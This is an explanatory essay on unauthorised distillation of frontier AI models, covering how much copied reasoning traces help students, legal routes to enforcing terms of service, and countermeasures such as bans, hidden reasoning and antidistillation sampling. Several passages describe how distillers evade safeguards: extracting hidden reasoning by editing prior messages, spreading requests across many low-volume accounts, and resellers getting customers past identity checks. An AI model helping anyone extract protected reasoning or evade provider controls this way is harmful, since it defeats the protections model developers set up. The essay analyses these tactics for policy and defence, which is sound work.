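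Nathan Lambert's position is also more qualified than either side usually presents it. He wrote in February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, that he would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what Chinese labs achieve in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining on web text. But he thought the larger collections of rival outputs could "meaningfully improve" those stages, and that a lab could gain a great deal in an area where it had no training pipeline of its own. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, is more sceptical and calls the effect "oversold". Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models.

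Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, took a middle position. She said that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs, but that several other factors matter at least as much and public information does not show how much it contributes. These views are partly compatible, because a lab could build its whole method around a rival's answers and still get most of its final performance from other work.

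### Gains from reasoning traces

The best-known measurements come from early 2025. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into Qwen and Llama models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model. The table shows results for R1 and for models with 32 billion weights on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024), 500 easier mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

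| Model | Examples from a teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning only | None | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| R1's Qwen student | About 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Not a student | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek trained both its student and the model in the second row from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, so the first row only approximates their starting point. The gains are still large, and the student did much better than the model that had only reinforcement learning.

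Part of s1's score came from a technique that makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop. Without it, s1 solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 8 for the chat version of Qwen. Muennighoff and colleagues had picked the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A model trained on the whole pool solved only one more problem, while a model trained on 1,000 questions picked at random solved four fewer. A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics, so Qwen probably already knew most of what it needed and learned from the traces to work through a problem at length.

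The student's own ability therefore matters a lot. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on the same data from R1, the model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, the one with 7 billion solved 55.5%, and the one with 14 billion solved 69.7%.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested newer commercial teachers on a small student, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on traces from Gemini, Claude and GPT models raised its score to between 52% and 55%. But Meta's chat version of this model scores 77.7% in Meta's tests, so much of the gain probably came from teaching a base model to write out its working. On the harder MATH test, the student scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone, and the traces added only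 one to five points.

In the same experiments, summaries of the reasoning also improved the student, though less than full traces did. Anthropic says that Claude now summarises its reasoning, partly to make the transcripts less useful for training. This probably reduces what a rival can gain but doesn't eliminate it.

### When a much stronger teacher adds little

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series separately with two teachers from the newer Qwen3.5 series. One teacher scored 16.7 points higher than the other on reasoning tests, but their students ended up 0.1 points apart.

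To explain this, Gu and colleagues split the score that the student receives for each word into two parts. Let $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that the strong teacher, the student and a weak model from the teacher's series give the word. Then

$$\log\frac{p_T}{p_S} = \log\frac{p_R}{p_S} + \log\frac{p_T}{p_R}$$

The first part reflects how the two series differ in their habits of writing and reasoning, and even the weak model would supply it. The second part reflects what the strong teacher does differently from the weak model from the same series, so the teacher's extra skill should appear there.

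Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student gives a word a probability of 0.4, the weak model 0.1 and the strong teacher 0.2. The first part is −1.39 and the second is +0.69, for a total of −0.69 after rounding. Training will lower the student's probability for the word, even though the strong teacher gives it twice the probability that the weak model does. Gu and colleagues found that a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights, which reasons worse than the student, pushed the student in the same direction as the strongest teacher on 70% of the text.

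They then removed the first part and trained on the second, penalizing the student for moving too far from its starting point. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests, with the strong Qwen3.5 model as teacher. Both kinds of on-policy distillation started from the students that had already copied the teacher's answers.

| Student | Before training | After copying answers | After standard on-policy distillation | After the corrected version |
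|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B (IBM) | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B (Ai2) | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |

For the two students from other developers, copying the teacher's text produced most of the improvement, and standard on-policy distillation added little. So this weakness mainly affects a method that a lab normally can't use on a rival's closed model, and it is not good evidence that copying Claude's answers fails.

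Other research suggests that copying also works across developers. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), Google's Gemma-2 teachers improved Qwen2.5 students on all five tasks. The larger teacher worked at least as well as the smaller one on four tasks, but on the fifth, the smaller teacher worked better for the smaller students.

But the highest-scoring model may not be the best teacher. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. The OpenThoughts project, one of his examples, got better students from Alibaba's QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. A student may learn more from steps it can follow and continue in its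 own way than from a more expert solution.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Much of the critics' case depends on the training that follows the copying. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model must write its own attempts at problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Beren therefore regards a rival's traces as a "cold start" for this process, and attributes the large gains in capability to the process itself. He says the usual bottlenecks are varied practice environments, reliable checking programs and good engineering, none of which the traces provide.

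DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a lab can skip the cold start, the initial training on worked reasoning examples. It trained R1-Zero from its V3 base model using only reinforcement learning, which raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model's training data included web pages containing OpenAI models' answers, so the run was not entirely free of rivals' outputs, but ordinary chatbot answers are a poor substitute for long reasoning traces.

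A short calculation shows what the cold start is worth. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.1\%$ per attempt, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. If copied traces raise $p$ to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Without the traces, the lab would need about 820 attempts to reach the same chance, or roughly 50 times as much computing for that problem. The advantage shrinks as the model improves and disappears for problems it already solves fairly often.

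This makes distillation partly a substitute for chips. Beren says a lab without a teacher can sample many answers from its own model, keep the good ones, train on them and repeat, but this takes some extra computing. A company with plenty of chips may easily spare it, but one facing American export controls may not. Interconnects also says that buying answers through an API gives a lab the benefit of more computing without a large cluster of its own. So a rival's data can be replaceable, as the critics say, and distillation can still weaken the chip controls, as Anthropic says.

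A teacher can also help during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues combined rewards for correct answers with a teacher's word-by-word preferences, but applied those preferences only to the student's successful attempts. Their Qwen3-4B student's average score rose from 46.3 to 59.0, compared with about 56.0 for on-policy distillation alone. This method also needs the teacher's probabilities, so a closed model's customers could not use it directly. They could ask the model to grade their student's answers, but Lambert doubts that this helps much and thinks the strongest models cost too much to use that way.

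### How much text the labs collected

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the accused labs harvested. The results from R1 and s1 make this believable. But the September report gives no figures for the gain and does not identify the student model, the method or the number of exchanges used. The comparison with the labs' harvests is also loose, because those in the report range from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges. A large gain would also be easy to obtain if the student was weak, as the Llama experiment shows.

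Comparing Anthropic's exchange counts with a training set requires converting them into tokens. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A much lower figure is also plausible, because many of a coding agent's requests return only a short command. The table shows the conversion under three assumptions.

| Harvest | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
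| DeepSeek, February disclosure | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| DeepSeek, two weeks in July | 12 billion | 121 billion | 303 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

Ai2's Olmo 3 had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times as large very reasonable. The exchanges in DeepSeek's February entry would amount to less than a fifth of the Olmo set even on the highest assumption, which supports Lambert's view that they had a negligible effect. The exchanges Alibaba collected are much harder to dismiss, because they would supply 15 billion tokens even at 1,000 tokens each and with only one in ten usable.

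Zhipu's case shows more directly how much useful data a lab may have obtained. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through the program that cleaned Claude's reasoning traces during ten days in June. If each exchange cleaned one trace, Zhipu processed nearly as many samples as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The true number may be much lower, since cleaning one trace could have taken several exchanges.

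Beyond a certain point, more text probably adds little. According to Lambert, fine-tuning sets have typically held around a million prompts with good answers, and finding the prompts is now often the hardest part. A lab with 151 million exchanges would have far more than it needs for fine-tuning, though it might also use them earlier in training.

### Heavy users and strong models

Alibaba has the most detected exchanges but does not seem to have the strongest model. Its total is about 44 times Zhipu's and more than six times Moonshot's, yet Lambert cites Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as examples of the level that Chinese labs have reached. If distillation were the main source of capability, one might expect Alibaba to be well ahead.

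The comparison is weak evidence, partly because Anthropic counted over different periods. Alibaba's daily rate was about eight times Zhipu's and only twice DeepSeek's. The counts also cover only the traffic to Claude that Anthropic detected, and Zhipu collected answers from another American company too. Some of the exchanges came too late to affect the models people are comparing.

Labs with weaker models may also distill more because they need it more. For example, one lab's model might score 50 on a test without distillation and 60 with heavy distillation, while a better lab's model might go from 70 to 72 with a little. The heavier user has the weaker model but gained five times as much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs depend on distillation most because large technology companies have better data of their own, and that losing access would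 be "a temporary setback". Alibaba's total doesn't fit the first claim well, since Alibaba is one of China's largest technology companies.

### Matched training runs

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how much capability it gained from a rival's outputs. As Interconnects notes, modern training has many stages, which "muddle the exact impact" of any one teacher. The direct way to measure the gain is to train copies of one large base model that differ only in where their example answers came from. One copy would learn from Claude's answers, another from an openly licensed model's answers to the same prompts, and a third from answers that the lab's own model wrote and a program checked. Every copy would then go through the same reinforcement learning.

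The copy trained on the open model's answers is essential because a Chinese lab that lost access to Claude could still use R1, Kimi or GLM as a teacher. The lab's gain from Claude is therefore Claude's advantage over the best permitted teacher, which could be much smaller than its advantage over no teacher.

The researchers should test the copies on new problems before and after reinforcement learning, and repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance. They should also keep training the weaker copies until they match the best one, and record how much extra computing this takes. If every copy reached the same score, but those trained without Claude's answers needed three times the computing, distillation would have saved the lab money and time without raising the highest score it could reach.

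Anthropic could run this experiment on an openly released base model without anyone's permission, and it could start by publishing the results it already has. The accused labs may have run smaller versions themselves, since a lab that adds a new source of data usually checks whether it helps. Cutting off these labs' access and seeing whether their next models fall behind would be a much weaker test, because the labs could train on another model's outputs instead and would be improving their other methods at the same time.

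## Whether terms of service can be enforced

A lab can close a rival's account whenever it likes, but it is much harder to get a court to stop the rival from training on answers it already has. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms. In September 2026, Anthropic listed countermeasures that included bans, blocked requests and identity checks, but no lawsuit.

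### Copyright in a model's answers

Copyright would be a lab's most useful right, because it binds even people who never agreed to the lab's terms. But American copyright protects only works with a human author. The US Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user picks the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes and wording, so copyright does not protect the poem. A federal court also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a machine-made picture. Karim notes that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case by March 2026.

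Henderson and Lemley argue that if a prompt is creative enough to deserve protection, the protected contribution is the user's. In unauthorised distillation, the user is the rival. Several developers also disclaim ownership of their models' answers or assign any rights in them to the customer.

Even if a lab owned the copyright in its model's outputs, it might not be able to stop a rival from training on them. Copyright does not cover ideas or methods, and a student model trained on Claude's solutions to coding problems learns ways of working more than particular sentences. The rival would still have copied the text into its training set, but it could argue fair use, as AI labs do when newspapers sue them.

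The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it gives labs little help if their models' outputs have no copyright. The Copyright Office has also said that bypassing a model's guardrails does not count as breaking such a lock. A lab could argue that its model contains copyrighted works and that its safeguards protect them, but that would give the publishers suing it an argument to use against it.

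### Breach of contract

Labs therefore rely on contracts. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) describes AI contracts as a workaround for deciding who gets what models learn, because lasting advantage comes more from accumulated learning than from any single output.

To win, a lab must show that the rival agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. Agreement is the easiest part to prove. American courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, as Anthropic requires of new customers. They are less consistent about sign-in pages that only mention the terms near a button, as ChatGPT's did when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

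Terms of service bind only the customer who agreed to them, so they may not apply to a lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did. The model's owner might have a claim against the customer whose conversations were sold, but that customer could be a small reseller using a false name.

Loss is also hard to prove. A rival that paid for the model's answers has given the model's owner revenue, so the owner must show that it lost more than it earned. The owner must also prove that the answers went into training, which is difficult without the rival's records. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that X could not show it was injured when public posts that belonged to its users were scraped. Henderson and Lemley expect a lab that disclaims ownership of its model's answers to have the same problem.

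Contract claims can still succeed. LinkedIn spent years in court with hiQ, a company that scraped its members' profiles. In 2022 the court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, a sum that would hardly deter a company that spends many millions of dollars training models.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

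A rival could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. The Copyright Act blocks state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can block them even when the text has no copyright, since one purpose of the rule is to stop states from protecting what Congress left unprotected.

Federal courts disagree about how far the rule reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, one of the regional appeals courts, held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the parties. Many courts follow that decision. The Second Circuit took a different view in 2022, in a case where Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law blocked the claim. Henderson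 and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, under the Ninth Circuit, whose position is less clear.

In the X case, Judge William Alsup also asked whether enforcing the terms would undermine the purpose of copyright law. Henderson and Lemley think enforcing a ban on training competing models would do so, because it would give labs control over text that nobody owns, take away rights the labs had told customers they had, and deny competitors the fair use defence that the labs rely on.

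A lab's best reply is that its terms restrict how customers use its service, rather than copying as such. This reply works better for Anthropic, whose terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product even if they copy no text. A ban on training on outputs looks more like the rule that Genius tried to enforce. However, the more directly a clause targets competition, the more open it is to challenge under competition law.

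### Competition law as a defence

A company may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, and a court rejected hiQ's claim that competition law required LinkedIn to give it access. Courts are more suspicious when a company offers access only if the customer agrees not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge let a case proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn gave better access to companies that signed non-compete agreements.

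The defence would work better for an American start-up than for DeepSeek, because Anthropic sells Claude to the start-up on condition that it doesn't build a rival, but refuses to sell to DeepSeek at all. The start-up would normally also have to show that Anthropic has market power, which is difficult when Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Google and the developers of open models.

A related doctrine, copyright misuse, stops owners from using a copyright to gain control over something it does not cover. In one leading case, a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. But misuse is a defence to a copyright claim, and the labs probably have no such claim over their models' answers.

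### Trade secrets

A trade secret claim requires information that is valuable because it is secret, reasonable efforts to protect it, and a defendant who obtained or used it improperly. A model's ordinary answers don't meet the first requirement, because the lab sells them to anyone who opens an account. American law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard terms can take away that freedom.

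Hidden reasoning traces have a better claim to trade secret protection, because labs try to conceal them. The federal trade secret statute also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret, so a rival that opened accounts under false names would be in a weaker position. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that scraping millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A lab could make the same argument about millions of answers. The rival could reply that the model wrote out its reasoning when asked, so the secret was poorly protected.

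### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Some courts used to apply it to people who had permission to use a website but broke its terms. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone with lawful access does not break the act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Training on answers from a valid account is therefore unlikely to be computer fraud. Henderson and Lemley also think that persuading a model to answer a question it was trained to refuse is not hacking.

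Using stolen passwords or access keys is different, because the user never had permission. A company that returns after a ban may also be liable. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after a formal demand to stop. But civil damages under the act mainly cover harm to computers and the cost of responding to the breach, not the value of a competing model.

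How the rival got the answers therefore largely determines which claims a lab can make.

| How the rival got the answers | Contract claim | Computer fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| Paid under its own name | Possible, if federal law does not override the terms | Unlikely |
| Opened accounts under false names | Possible, if the lab can identify the rival | Uncertain, but stronger after a ban |
| Used stolen credentials | Uncertain, because the rival may have accepted no terms | Strong |
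| Bought transcripts or took text from the web | Unlikely | Unlikely |

### Why a lab might choose not to sue

A lab that sued to enforce its terms of service could harm its own business by winning. If a court ruled that terms of service can forbid training on text, websites could cite the ruling against the labs that scraped them. Henderson and Lemley think that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be better off if most contractual limits on scraping were unenforceable. They suggest this may be why Google had not sued over the scraping of YouTube. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand records of how the lab had trained its own models.

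A judgment is useful only if the loser has assets within the court's reach. In its June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States, so suing Alibaba could be worthwhile. It would be harder to collect from a private company that keeps its assets in China.

A lab loses little by keeping an unenforceable ban, since some customers will obey it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid.

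### Bans and identity checks

Labs can control access to their own services without a court's approval. Anthropic tries to detect distillation attempts by looking for unusual patterns in account metadata and by using classifiers, which are models trained to recognise suspicious requests. It tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban all the accounts together. It can also require customers to prove their identity and bans those who fail.

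Closing accounts does not shut down the resellers who supply them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who open accounts in bulk, help customers past identity checks and take local payments. Their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, as well as AI companies. The resellers also sell records of the conversations on the side, which helps them charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Since they earn most of their money from ordinary users, they would have a reason to replace banned accounts even if no lab wanted training data.

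Anthropic's figures show how differently campaigns can spread their traffic. The last column divides the number of exchanges by the number of accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
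| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | Over 3 million | About 11,000 |

If all of Zhipu's traffic went through those 273 accounts, they averaged about 1,100 requests a day each, which is easy to notice. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer than six, no more than an ordinary customer might send. A limit on each account's use would therefore not stop distillers who spread their requests across enough accounts, unless the lab could link the accounts in some other way.

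Stricter detection also flags more honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's million accounts belong to distillers. A test that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. The lab can reduce the harm by asking flagged customers for identification before banning them, but some people have good reasons not to give a company their documents.

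Independent researchers are especially exposed to enforcement because safety tests can involve thousands of automated prompts, some designed to defeat refusals. Henderson and Lemley report that some companies have used their terms to intimidate people investigating their models' weaknesses. In 2024 OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. A lab could reduce this problem by registering researchers in advance, but it would then choose who may test its products.

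### Shared intelligence

A banned distiller can move to another lab's model, so the labs want to warn one another. Several belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article argues that exchanging narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent network, would probably be lawful. It recommends that the competition authorities issue a statement like their 2014 one on cybersecurity, followed by protection in statute.

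The labs have some reason to be cautious, because a list of suspected distillers shared among the leading labs could shut an honest start-up out of all their models at once. If competitors keep such a list, companies should at least be able to find out that they are on it and appeal.

### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Labs can also make answers less useful for training, as Anthropic does by summarising Claude's reasoning, but customers and researchers then see less of how the model reached its answer. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's hidden reasoning in a conversation. This blocks a common way to extract the reasoning, but it may inconvenience developers who edit long conversations for ordinary reasons. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic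 has also strengthened the isolation between its models.

A more aggressive method changes the words that the teacher writes. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues adjust the teacher's probability for each possible next token:

$$p'(v) \propto p_T(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's usual probability for token $v$, $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much training on that token would worsen a student's performance at a chosen task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The lab cannot examine the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It shifts that model's weights slightly in a direction that worsens performance at the task, then checks which tokens became more likely. Training on those tokens would push a student the same way.

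Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the values of $\lambda\Delta$ are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The new probabilities are about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The third word, which the teacher would rarely have written, becomes almost three times as likely. These numbers are invented and the change is large, but they illustrate the method's drawback. To make its answers worse for training a student, the lab moves them away from its own model's best answers, and honest customers receive the same altered answers. In tests on mathematics problems, Savani and colleagues' method gave a better trade-off than simply making the teacher's choices more random.

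The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI advises labs to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest or reach maximum use immediately, and to "subtly alter responses" only when they suspect distillation. This protects most customers, but it is harder than a ban on those suspected by mistake. Unlike a banned customer, who can appeal, they may never find out that their answers are worse. A researcher in that position could publish misleading results about the model's safety. The risk is greater because honest customers made up more than 90% of those flagged in the earlier example.

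A careful distiller may soon notice altered answers. The agencies say that Chinese companies evaluate the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. A lab can run code or check a mathematical result before training on it, so any alterations would have to pass those tests.

### The White House memorandum and bills in Congress

Michael Kratsios's memorandum accusing foreign actors of distillation, NSTM-4, went to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The administration promised in the memorandum to tell American AI companies about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum itself imposed no penalty. The next day, according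 to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), introduced on 15 April according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts who had helped them. The government would publish a list of attackers and report to Congress each year for three years. Officials would then vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their property.

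The bill could lead to sanctions for breaching terms of service that courts might not enforce. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes concerns that the bill relies too heavily on breach of those terms to define extraction. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time, so private companies would partly decide what exposes a foreign firm to sanctions. Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists, because otherwise it could rely on accusations by the labs that nobody had independently checked. Both changes would make the bill fairer and keep it focused on the conduct its supporters mostly complain about.

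Just Security reported that Congress might add the bill to the annual defence act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of that act and a Senate committee had approved another. The distillation bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more modest proposal, under which the standards institute NIST would develop guidance on defending against distillation. Guidance would not deter a determined lab, but it could help smaller American developers that lack Anthropic's security staff.

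### Sanctions and China's response

The United States has threatened sanctions more readily than it has used them. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation.

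China threatened countermeasures in response to the September advisory, which gives Washington another reason to hesitate. The two countries trade in far more than AI, so if the US imposed sanctions over the use of Claude's answers, Chinese retaliation could hurt American companies that have no connection to Claude.

Sanctions would also affect American businesses directly. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that freezing a lab's property would raise hard questions for companies whose products use its open models. It suggests licences and transition periods to limit the disruption. It also argues that leaving sanctions to the president's discretion gives the government something to bargain with. That works only if the Chinese labs believe the president might impose sanctions, and they are less likely to believe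 it each time the government backs down.

Blacklisting a lab would not by itself stop it from buying answers through resellers. It might make distillation less attractive by restricting the lab's access to American technology, but a lab that cannot buy chips has even more reason to train on someone else's answers. Sanctioning the resellers would be more direct, but others could replace them as long as ordinary users still wanted access. Uren notes that the brief export controls on Anthropic's newest models probably prevented Chinese distillation of them, but only because nobody else could use the models either. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

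### Detected volume after the bans

Anthropic detected more distillation after its February disclosure than before. From Alibaba alone, it counted an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day between 22 April and 5 June, and about 1.6 million a day from May to July. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

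These numbers don't prove that the bans failed, because Alibaba might have collected more without the bans. Anthropic's detection also improved during this period. A lab with better detection can report more distillation while losing fewer answers, because it blocks some of the requests it recognises. A falling count could mean that distillers had given up or that they had become harder to detect. MiniMax, for example, has no count in the September report, but it may have been collecting answers through the reseller that Anthropic suspects it of running.

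Transcripts bought from data vendors cause a similar problem. They may come from thousands of real customers making ordinary requests. A rival could train on every answer without the provider seeing any sign of a distillation campaign.

Resellers' prices might be a better measure of enforcement. If bans and identity checks made access scarce, Chinese customers should pay more for it. Discounts of 70% to 90% in July suggest access was still plentiful, though some resellers keep prices low by secretly substituting cheaper models. Investigators could buy access regularly, check that the answers come from the advertised model, and record the price and how long each account lasts. A rising price for genuine answers would be fairly good evidence that enforcement was working.

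In the one clear case of a safeguard changing a distiller's plans, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable but then turned to models its staff considered less well protected.
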